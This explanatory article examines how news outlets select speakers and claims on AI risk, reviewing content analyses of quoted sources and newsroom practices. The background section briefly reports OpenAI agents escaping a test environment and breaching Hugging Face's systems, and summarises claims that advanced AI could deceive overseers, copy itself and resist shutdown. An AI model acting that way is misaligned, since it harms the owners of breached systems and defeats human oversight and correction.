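# How news media select speakers and claims on AI risk

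## Background: AI risk as a news story

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm, whether to one person misled by a chatbot or to everyone alive. Specialists discuss it in technical papers, company documents and government reports that few other people read. The wider public hears about it largely through newspapers, broadcasters and news sites, whose staff choose which people to quote and which of their claims to repeat. Some critics say that journalists repeat the AI industry's promises without checking them. Others say that journalists frighten the public with talk of the end of the world, and a few make both criticisms.

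### Kinds of risk

The dangers called AI risk differ enormously in size. Present harms are damage AI already does, such as fraud, discrimination or unsafe chatbot advice. In July 2023, three British newspapers gave front-page space to a chatbot that had "urged" an intruder at Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, according to Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023). Present harms can also be large. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, counts data centres and the use of AI in war among them.

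Large accidents and misuse could hurt many people or disable essential services, but humanity as a whole would survive them. In misuse, a person directs the AI to do damage, such as by helping to design a pathogen or attacking a power grid, while in an accident nobody intends the damage. An accident of a worrying type, though not a disastrous one, happened in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that they then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

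Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Journalists often write "existential risk" instead, a broader term that can also cover a permanent loss of human control without mass death. Nothing of the kind has happened, so any example is hypothetical. Developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing them line by line. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that developers have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". Companies also want AI systems to design their own successors. If that work ran faster than people could follow, it might produce a system more capable than its makers. Such a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist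 being shut down, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that the entrepreneur Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a figure of 25%, but for the chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different and vaguer outcome. All three numbers are personal judgements, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

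Reporters do not agree on how common such fears are among experts. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished in September 2026, describes the view that AI will lead to extinction as a fringe opinion in the industry. Axios wrote in the same week that some of the field's most influential figures had voiced the fear for years. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Journal was describing people who think that AI *will* kill everyone and Axios was describing people who think that it *might*, a distinction that a headline can easily lose.

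The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, groups risks by cause instead of size: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It therefore covers ordinary online crime in the same chapter as biological weapons, and loss of control alongside everyday unreliability. Sorting by size suits the study of news better, because the usual complaint is about the size of the claims that get reported. However, the categories change over time, as some harms that were forecasts in 2023 have since occurred. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) up to August 2026, finds that actual incidents already include criminal misuse and threats to reliable information and to critical systems.

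### Who speaks about it

Company executives are the most familiar speakers, and they disagree about AI risk. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said their own best models were dangerous and needed regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with President Donald Trump that there had been too much alarmism. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) covers both positions.

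Laboratory researchers at these companies build and test the models. They can describe work that outsiders never see, and some of them become much better known when they leave. Academics study AI or its effects from universities, and they also disagree about the technology and the coverage. David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, rated media reporting on AI about two out of ten. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* starts from that rating.

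Campaigners want to change policy or public opinion. Those most concerned with extinction include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Campaigners have learned that publicity takes skill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a panel that April on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, attended. He had founded a research organisation, Palisade Research, then concluded that the field had plenty of research but too few people to explain it.

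Officials include heads of government, legislators and the staff of agencies that test AI models. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The people already affected by AI include workers whose jobs it has taken over, families whose children took a chatbot's advice, and residents who live beside data centres. They rarely have a title to show in a caption, but they can have political influence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch of at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

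People move between these groups, so any count of speakers by group is less exact than it looks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an advocacy organisation. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team and now has a post at the University of California, Berkeley. Conrad Stosz ran the US government's AI testing centre before joining a company that evaluates models for the laboratories. A reporter can give readers a reason to trust Kokotajlo by introducing him as a former OpenAI researcher, or a reason for caution by introducing him as a campaigner. Scholars face the same choice when they assign speakers to categories for a content analysis, in which they systematically code and count features of a sample of news items.

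### How a claim becomes news

In gatekeeping, editors, reporters and producers decide which speakers and claims get into the news. They have lost some of this power to social media. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he posted his reasons on X, where they drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. But newsrooms still decide whether such posts reach people who don't use X.

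A news value is a feature of an event or claim, such as conflict or surprise, that makes journalists more likely to report it. Journalists are therefore more likely to cover a scientist who turns against his own invention, a story with both features, than a proposal to amend the reporting duties of AI developers, which usually has neither, even when its consequences could be large.

A news peg is the event that gives an outlet a reason to run a story today. In AI coverage, the peg is often a company's announcement of a new model. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it (*AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*). Those questions take longer to answer, and no event marks when they are answered.

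A frame is the angle of a story, which makes some causes, dangers and remedies stand out over others. News outlets can frame the same facts very differently, as they did with the warnings of September 2026. The Los Angeles Times column presented a whistleblower's act of defiance, with the technology as the danger and regulation as the remedy. The Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from the warnings and presented them as a possible move before an election and two stock-market listings.

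Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and politicians think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the idea its standard form in 1972. Two parents who approached Congressman Josh Gottheimer at a school hockey match in September 2026 illustrate it. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, they raised their worries about AI and asked him, "What is going on?" AI had become more important to them, but they expressed no view in their question on what Congress should do.

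### From 2023 to September 2026

Extinction risk circulated for years among AI researchers and on specialist forums before general news took it up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. At the start of May, Hinton confirmed that he had left Google, and CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks, not to criticise the company. He warned of more than extinction, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) gave prominence to his warning about convincing hoaxes. Later that month hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war (AFP, *Doomsday tech*, 2026). Others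 who left their companies included Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. On September 8 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and PBS News Hour opened with the story the next evening. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), though hostile to the coverage, recorded that AI was the top story on the ABC and NBC evening newscasts within a week. *Time* magazine put "The AI Tipping Point" on its cover, and Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) attacked the choice. The coverage extended beyond the United States. A Russian press review, Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами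 работают над уничтожением человечества»*, included warnings and commentary from *Der Spiegel* in Hamburg and *The Times* in London.

### The argument in four premises

Much of the criticism of this coverage rests on one argument. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, came close to stating it in full when she wrote that a vague warning had gone mainstream without naming a law to pass or a project to stop, and was more likely to create anxiety than change. Her target was mainly the speaker. The argument about the news media puts the responsibility on those who select, and it has four premises:

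1. Outlets favour certain speakers. Fame, an inside position or a dramatic story gets a person quoted more readily than knowledge of the subject does.
2. Outlets favour sweeping statements, meaning short claims of very large harm or benefit, made without their reasoning or conditions.
3. This displaces policy detail. Policy proposals, which state who should do what about AI, by which rule and under which conditions, get less room than they would otherwise have had.
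4. Public and political understanding suffers. Citizens and lawmakers grasp AI risk less well than they would with different coverage.

Sweeping statements about AI include promises as well as warnings, and some can be read as either. BBC's *Newspaper headlines* shows that in November 2023 the front pages of *The Times* and the *Daily Telegraph* both highlighted Musk's claim that AI would remove the need for all jobs, which readers could take as a promise of leisure or a threat of ruin. Clearer promises have a longer history in the news. Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, cites a study of British coverage from 2018 that described journalists as building up the expectation of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". He concludes that coverage overall follows industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, though he grants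 that sensational stories about killer robots exist too. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) treats the complaints about industry hype and sensationalism as one, because he thinks the technology industry also persuaded the press to accept the doomsday talk. The second premise covers all these cases, since an outlet that printed only optimistic forecasts would satisfy it as fully as one that printed only predictions of doom.

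Each premise can be true or false without the others. Outlets might well prefer insiders, for example, and still quote them at length with all their qualifications. Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention at a time when Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger were also warning about AI. This observation is about who gets attention and doesn't show how much of their reasoning outlets publish.

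Sweeping statements do not necessarily displace policy proposals from coverage. Musk made his claim about jobs in an interview with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, just after Sunak had struck a deal for governments to vet new AI models, and *The Times* reported both the claim and the deal. A dramatic story may even lead to more coverage of policy detail. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026), the editor Brett Neely said that interest in AI coverage had grown after the September resignation. He pointed to a report his team had since produced on the outside evaluators who test AI models, which included their complaint that they get too little time. To show displacement, a critic would have to compare the space that proposals received with the space they would have received in a quieter month, which may have been close to none. Proposals may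 also be missing from a story because the speaker did not offer any.

A shortage of policy detail in the news also doesn't prove that anyone understands less. Legislators can learn from staff and hearings, and Gottheimer had already introduced bills on AI oversight before the parents at the hockey match stopped him. Understanding is also different from worry. A person who becomes more afraid after reading about AI may have been misled or may have learned something true, depending on how large the risk is, which experts disagree about.

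Finally, people could misunderstand AI risk even if reporters selected speakers and claims without bias. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear the figure as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave it as the chance of a crash just before take-off. Many readers will hear it that way even when a reporter quotes the number correctly, names the speaker and adds the context.

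## Who is quoted on AI

Content analyses can test whether outlets favour certain speakers by counting the people quoted in articles and sorting them by employer or expertise. Several teams have done this for AI since 2018, and their results seem to contradict each other. People from technology companies made up two thirds of the speakers in one American newspaper, while people from business of any kind made up less than a third in ten German newspapers. The gap reflects both a real difference in whom the newspapers quote and differences in what the researchers chose to count.

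### Ten German newspapers

*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count. It covers articles about AI that writes text, published between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1 April 2024. The articles come from ten German newspapers and magazines, including the tabloid *BILD*, the weekly *Der Spiegel* and regional papers such as the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. Two of the country's most influential dailies, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, are missing because of limits on the database and the team's time.

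The search produced 905 relevant articles, about 0.11% of everything the ten titles published in those months. Software picked out 10,422 names from them. The researchers discarded companies, chatbots and people whom an article mentioned but did not quote, either directly or indirectly. This left 1,247 speakers, in 689 articles, who had made at least one statement about large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

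Of these speakers, 30.1% came from business and 29.8% from science, a difference that chance could easily explain. Politicians and officials made up 11.9%, people from education 5.8% and people from culture 5.5%. The rest included journalists, doctors and representatives of non-profit groups.

The figure of 1,247 counts appearances in the German articles, so a person quoted in five articles counts five times. About 860 different people appeared, 715 of them only once. The other 145 accounted for 43% of all appearances. Elon Musk appeared most often, with 33 appearances, followed by Sam Altman with 32. Together they made up about 5% of the total.

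Speakers from business make up a larger share in German articles on AI than in news about other sciences. Lüders and colleagues list studies of coverage of cloning, stem cells and infectious diseases in which scientists were typically the largest group. Politicians make up a smaller share in the AI articles than in coverage of climate change or Covid-19.

However, "business" here means any company, including many that only use AI. Between July and September 2023, slightly more than half of the businesspeople spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it, and showed no special knowledge of it. The share of speakers from companies that develop AI must therefore have been below 30%.

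The science category has the opposite problem, because it includes researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind. Lüders and colleagues found 54 scientists whose research was tied to an organisation with interests of its own. When they moved all 54 to the business category, its share rose to 34.4%, independent science fell to 25.5%, and the difference became statistically significant. This probably overstates the business share slightly, because the codebook had coders include "AI experts" with no known employer among the tied scientists, and some of those may have had no link to a company.

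The reclassification changed the team's conclusion. In the earlier version of the study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, they wrote that their results did not support the fear of an industry-led debate. In the published version, which used the same articles and speakers, they wrote that the results partially supported it.

### Building AI, explaining it and judging it

A speaker's employer is only a rough guide to what they know, so Lüders and colleagues also sorted speakers by expertise. People with "performative" expertise can build AI systems. The team's example is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had worked on a language model at Google. People with "epistemic" expertise, such as Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, can explain how the systems work and what their limits are. People with "evaluating" expertise, such as Sandra Wachter, who studies the regulation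 and ethics of AI at Oxford, judge what AI does to society. The earlier version called this last type "moral" expertise, but the team renamed it to include lawyers, psychologists and others whose judgements are not strictly ethical.

The coder assigned these types in steps:

1. Did the speaker say anything about language models in the article? If not, the coding stopped.
2. Did the article call the speaker an expert, or use a synonym such as "specialist"?
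3. If it did not, did the speaker offer only inside information, such as company secrets or staff matters? Anyone who did was an insider and not an expert.
4. What did the speaker's job imply about the type of expertise? The coder looked at the content of the statements only when the job left this open.

Lüders and colleagues use Altman to illustrate how they decide whether a speaker counts as an AI expert. In January 2023 *Der Tagesspiegel* quoted his warning that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to seem great. He passed the first step because he was talking about a language model. The sentence did not call him an expert, and it revealed no inside knowledge, since anyone who had tried ChatGPT could have said the same. Although he was only evaluating a product, he qualified because he ran OpenAI and therefore counted as someone who builds AI.

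Under the rule about insiders, a whistleblower who reveals only what happened inside a company does not count as an expert. The team reasons that experts are people whom others can consult, and nobody can ask about a secret without knowing that it exists. The definition is defensible, but it excludes some of the speakers whom critics of the coverage have most in mind.

About 730 of the 1,247 speakers had some form of expertise. Of these, 41% were builders, 25% were evaluators and 20% were explainers. The rest included technology columnists. Four in five builders came from companies. Half of the evaluators were scientists, and the others included the novelist John Grisham and the head of a German consumer organisation, Ramona Pop.

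Lüders and colleagues conclude that the coverage was short of independent explanation, but their coding rules partly produce this result. The codebook classes a speaker who works on language models as an explainer if they belong to an independent research institution or a scientific agency, and as a builder if not. A DeepMind scientist who described what neural networks cannot do would count as a builder. It is therefore unsurprising that 147 of the 150 explainers came from science. The numbers are better evidence of where technical speakers worked than of what they told readers. Technical speakers outside independent research outnumbered those inside it by two to one.

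The coding of expertise was also unreliable. Two people coded the same speakers separately and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. The expertise variable scored 0.67 in a first trial and 0.90 in a second, after the team had refined it, but fell below 0.8 again in the final check. A single coder then classified the whole sample. The builders' lead is large enough that a fair number of mistakes would not erase it, unless they all ran in one direction. The gap between evaluators and explainers is not statistically significant even if every classification is right. The split between business and science is unaffected because it does not depend on the expertise variable.

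### The New York Times

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis for the website Tech Policy Press, Barakat (2024) examined articles on AI in the *New York Times* from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Of all the people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society organisations.

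The difference from Germany is larger than it first appears, because Barakat counted only technology firms while the German team counted every kind of company. Timing can't explain much of the difference, since her three months fall inside the German period. The choice of newspaper and articles probably matters more. For the *New York Times*, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are domestic companies, and their lawsuits and rivalries are national business news. One of Barakat's examples is a report on a case that Musk's company X brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had studied antisemitic posts on the platform. Any sample with many such stories will include many speakers from technology companies. The German sample contained only articles about AI that writes text, some of them from regional papers, and in the early months most speakers were people who had tried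 it or had to deal with it.

Barakat does not give the number of articles or her rules for classifying people, so it is hard to tell how much the events of one winter shaped the result. Her 67% is good evidence of a strong tilt at one influential newspaper in one quarter. She suggests that other mainstream outlets probably have the same tilt, but the German figures give some reason to doubt this.

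Her close reading found details that percentages miss. The newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but introduced a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". In another article, "civil society groups and academics" warned that talk of competition with China could hurt efforts to regulate AI, but the article named none of them. A count of named people omits anonymous warnings like this one. The German count has the same limitation because its software looked for personal names. It missed statements attributed only to an organisation, such as "OpenAI said" or a comment from a consumer group without a named spokesperson.

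### Earlier counts in Britain, the United States and Canada

The idea that industry leads the conversation about AI owes a lot to Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which studied eight months of reporting in six UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles. Yet only 33% of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Academics made up 17% of sources, and there were about a sixth as many government sources as industry ones.

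The British and German studies report similar figures for business, at 33% and 30%, but the share of scientists was 17% in Britain and 30% in Germany. Some of that difference may reflect a change over time, since the arrival of ChatGPT gave reporters a technology that needed explaining. But the studies also differ in country, outlets and subject, as the British study covered all kinds of AI.

In 2019, some of the same researchers studied which academics get into the news. Their Reuters Institute paper, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, covers the 150 most cited AI researchers with academic posts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They counted how often 114 British and American outlets had mentioned each researcher since 1980. The 49 researchers with ties to industry (16%) received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The ten most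 mentioned researchers in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the 300 received none.

Of these studies, the 2019 one comes closest to testing the premise. Companies employ many of the people who know most about AI, so showing favouritism requires some estimate of how often company speakers ought to be quoted. The Reuters Institute team used academic citations as a yardstick and found no statistically significant relation between a researcher's citations and mentions in the news. Ties to industry were the strongest predictor of mentions. The team's statistical model estimated that researchers with these ties received about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Simple averages from the team's figures give smaller but still large ratios, roughly 8 in Britain and 11 in the United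 States.

Citations measure influence among colleagues, though, and a much-cited specialist may have little to say about a reporter's question. Some researchers may also have gained their industry post because they were already well known, since technology companies were hiring prominent academics in those years. The study ends in September 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

For *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to find the people and organisations named in 7,244 articles from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021. Computer scientists who worked on AI were the experts named most often. Geoffrey Hinton appeared more often in the English-language press and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, in the French. No scholar from the critical study of AI, which examines its social effects, appeared more than 40 times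 in the decade.

The Canadian team did not read this as the reverse of an industry-led debate, though it appears to be one. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* explains that many of the scientists also held, or had held, senior positions in bodies that promote the adoption of AI, such as an institute that distributes public money to research chairs. They spoke both as experts and as representatives of a network with an interest in optimism, a second role that a coder would miss by recording only their university affiliation.

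Newspapers had been quoting Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most visible Canadian scientists, for years before both became famous for their warnings about AI. Bengio is the first listed signatory of the March 2023 pause letter, and Hinton left Google that May. A count of names can show that reporters keep returning to the same people, but not what those people say.

The balance of speakers can differ outside Europe and North America. A 2025 study by Huang and Gadavanij, cited in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), found that government and corporate voices dominate Chinese coverage of AI in education, while students and teachers hardly appear.

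### How the unit changes the answer

Some of these contradictions would remain even if every team had read the same newspapers. Suppose a newspaper runs five articles on AI. Three report announcements by one company, and each quotes the company's chief executive three times and a different professor once. The fourth, about chatbots in schools, quotes a fourth professor and a teacher once each. The fifth, about a proposed law, quotes a minister and a lobbyist for another technology company once each.

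| What the researcher counts | Companies | Universities | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the article | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Articles with at least one such speaker | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Appearances (one person in one article) | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Different people | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Separate quotations | 10 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The coverage is industry-led when measured by subject, and even more so when measured by quotations. It is perfectly balanced when measured by appearances. If each person is counted only once, academics outnumber company speakers by two to one. All five rows are correct, but they measure different things. The last row shows whose words take up the most space, which none of the studies above reports.

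The British study's majority of industry stories belongs in the first row, and the German balance between business and science belongs in the third. Similar figures from different rows don't necessarily confirm each other. Lüders and colleagues cite a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan and colleagues, in which 64.7% of 399 articles contained a source from business. This figure measures something different from Barakat's 67%, though the two are close, because Chuan and colleagues counted articles, many of which had other sources too: 29.1% contained a researcher and 23.6% an expert from outside the sciences, such as a scholar of ethics. Lüders and colleagues combine those two groups and read the study as showing a near balance between experts and business.

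The institutions that publish the figures can mix up the units. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the British study stated that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources, but the Reuters Institute's report of the following year gave the same 33% as a share of *unique sources*.

### Television and stories about risk

Nearly all of this evidence covers AI or chatbots in general, so a review of a translation program counts as much as a warning of catastrophe. The German, Canadian and *New York Times* figures also come from written articles, and their shares may not apply to television, where a report usually has time for fewer speakers than a newspaper feature. No published count from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover who speaks about AI on television, or who speaks in stories specifically about AI risk.

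*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines which risks the news reports in different countries rather than who is quoted. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) asks who promotes the idea of AI as an existential risk in British news and whose views are missing. She closely reads selected articles, which can show how a story treats its speakers but not what share of quotes each group of speakers gets across the press.

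The German study's monthly figures are the closest thing to a count of who is quoted in stories about AI risk. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, the largest group of speakers was people without special knowledge who used the technology or had to cope with it. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, builders made up 35% of speakers and evaluators 18%, while users and other affected people fell to 15%. Lüders and colleagues suggest that reporters turned to experts because the letter changed the subject from a handy tool to a possible danger. The timing fits, but the April figures are based on about 130 speakers. Evaluators also became more prominent between July and September 2023, and the team knew of no event that would explain it.

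## How reporters and producers choose a speaker

Elon Musk and Sam Altman appeared more often than anyone else in the German articles about chatbots, but counting appearances doesn't show why reporters kept choosing them. Reporters may favour the industry, or they may choose whoever makes their work easier, regardless of side. Research on newsrooms gives more support to the second explanation, though companies are better able than most sources to make reporters' work easier.

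### From the news peg to the studio

Suppose an AI company announces a new model at ten in the morning and warns that criminals could use it to break into computer networks. The announcement is the news peg. A newspaper editor wants an article by five o'clock, and a television producer wants a guest for a live programme at seven. Both need someone who can say how serious the danger is.

Reporters and producers start with a shortlist, drawn mostly from their own contacts and recent coverage. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) imagines a reporter working alone on a Sunday who has to write quickly about new dietary guidelines. The reporter will most likely call a familiar person known for having opinions on the subject. Brigitte Huber, who studied how experts get into the Austrian news, found that networks and trust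 were central to the choice. An AI company's press release probably already includes a quotation from its chief executive, which reporters can use without calling anyone.

The reporter then calls an expert, seeking an explanation, a quotation or both. Erik Albæk, a Danish political scientist whose work Time reviews, found that journalists sometimes have a conclusion in mind and need an expert to state it, because the norms of objectivity stop them from stating it themselves. If the expert disagrees, the journalist can try another. In other cases the expert changes the reporter's idea of what the story is. Fermiano and Goerg interviewed 12 specialists on AI and society for *From Hype to Reality*, a study for the Pulitzer Center, which funds and trains journalists. One specialist recalled reporters who knew they were supposed to be concerned about a product and wanted to hear quickly why it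 was bad.

A newspaper reporter can still recover from a poor choice by calling more people and leaving the first one out. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for the journal *Science*, told Time that he keeps talking to experts until he hears nothing new. He can't tell which of ten virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom their colleagues respect and ask each about the others' claims. Few reporters can do this in an afternoon. *Selected by expertise?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Attar and Lehmkuhl, cites Huber's finding that an article usually includes comments from only one expert.

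Before confirming a guest for live television, a producer or booker usually holds a pre-interview, an off-air conversation about what the guest would say. It helps the producer brief the presenter and also serves as an audition. A guest who needs three minutes to reach the point is a risk, because nobody can shorten the answer during a live programme. If the conversation goes well, the producer books the guest for a fixed time, arranges a studio or video link, and settles the caption that tells viewers who is speaking. Recorded television reports are closer to print, since an editor can cut a long interview to one sentence.

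Television also seems to use experts less often than print or online news. Time cites a 2013 study of nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television.

### What makes a speaker useful

The sociologist Herbert Gans watched journalists work at two American television networks and two news magazines in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Deciding What's News* (1979), he reported that they preferred sources who had been useful before and who gave them a lot of information for little effort. They also wanted sources to be reliable, trustworthy, authoritative and articulate. Most of these qualities save a journalist time finding or checking information.

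Daniel Nölleke, a German communication scholar, later described the criteria as "expert factors", by analogy with news values. According to Godulla's review *Experten im Journalismus* (2014), he combined interviews with a content analysis, mostly of print and television. As Lüders and colleagues summarise his earlier work, journalists value speakers mainly for practical traits such as reliability and superficial ones such as prominence, attractiveness and concise language. Expertise gets only a brief mention. Lüders and colleagues suspect that knowledge matters more when the subject is a new technology, because reporters need somebody to explain it.

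Being available before a deadline has no obvious connection with knowing the subject. Companies and campaign groups employ press officers to return calls, while a professor may be teaching until the deadline has passed. Interest groups in Denmark found that they could win attention by carrying out surveys and publishing reports, which made them a convenient source of expertise. The Danish researchers Laursen and Trapp found that think tanks and non-governmental organisations accounted for more than half of the appearances in three newspapers. The public relations industry also supplies commentators to hurried reporters. According to Time, British national newspapers have published comments from some who had false credentials or did not exist.

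Rank is a much better guide than fame to what a speaker knows, at least when the rank comes from work on the subject. A professor of machine learning probably understands language models, and a chief executive knows what the company plans to release. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues review several older studies of scientists in the news, most of which found at best a weak link between expertise and public presence. In Shepherd's 1981 study of the American controversy over marijuana, 69% of the quoted scientists had never been cited on the subject in a scientific journal, and most of them had never done research on it. Dunwoody and Ryan found in 1987 that 61% of scientists had given interviews on topics with little or no connection to their research.

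Reporters can choose well-qualified speakers. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that German press coverage of Covid-19 in the first half of 2020 favoured scientists with a strong record of cited research, who were also more eminent on average than those in coverage of earlier pandemics. Coverage of AI before ChatGPT looks more like the older pattern, since the Reuters Institute's 2019 study found no significant relation between a researcher's citations and mentions in the news. But a reporter covering a pandemic knows which discipline to ask, while the danger of advanced AI involves computer science, security, economics and politics, and no single research record covers all of them.

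A former employee may be the only person who can tell the public that an AI laboratory skipped a safety test, but that doesn't mean they can forecast what AI will do to the world in 2035. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic forecasters and found that even access to classified information did not separate the better ones from the worse, as he and the journalist Dan Gardner explain in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). A reporter who interviews someone from inside an AI company therefore has good reason to trust their account of the company more than their forecast.

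Reporters can't judge much about a speaker's expertise from brevity. Some people can be brief because they understand a subject thoroughly, and others because they have memorised a line. Brevity matters most on live television, where the preference for it may exclude a researcher whose honest answer has several conditions. Choosing speakers for their willingness to commit to a clear opinion is more troubling, because that willingness may go with worse judgement, at least in forecasting.

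Previous appearances can outweigh all of these. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues think that one of the most important reasons journalists choose an expert is probably that another journalist chose the same person earlier. This is partly sensible, because a guest who spoke clearly on a rival programme last week has shown an ability that a newcomer has not. But if the rival's producer never checked what the guest knew, the second producer repeats the mistake. Each appearance also makes another more likely. In the German Covid-19 sample, 87% of the scientists appeared only once, while the top 1%, about two people, received 17% of all references to scientists. The most prominent, the virologist Christian Drosten, was highly qualified, but the same process could have given prominence to someone who was not.

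### Tetlock's test of confident experts

For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism to predict political and economic events, according to the presenter who interviewed him in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. The total is given as 82,000 predictions in the radio interview but 28,000 in Tetlock's essay with Gardner. These figures could both be right if the larger one counts every outcome separately, since 28,000 questions with three outcomes each would give about 84,000 ratings.

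The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Style of thinking distinguished good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock used the name "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of themselves. "Foxes" drew on many kinds of information and were often happy to say "maybe". Foxes did modestly better than chance, and hedgehogs did worse.

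Tetlock later wrote in *Superforecasting*, as quoted by Time, that "the more famous an expert was, the less accurate he was". He thinks the media prefer hedgehogs because they tell clear stories and offer better soundbites. He told WNYC that programmes like to set one entertaining hedgehog against another with the opposite politics.

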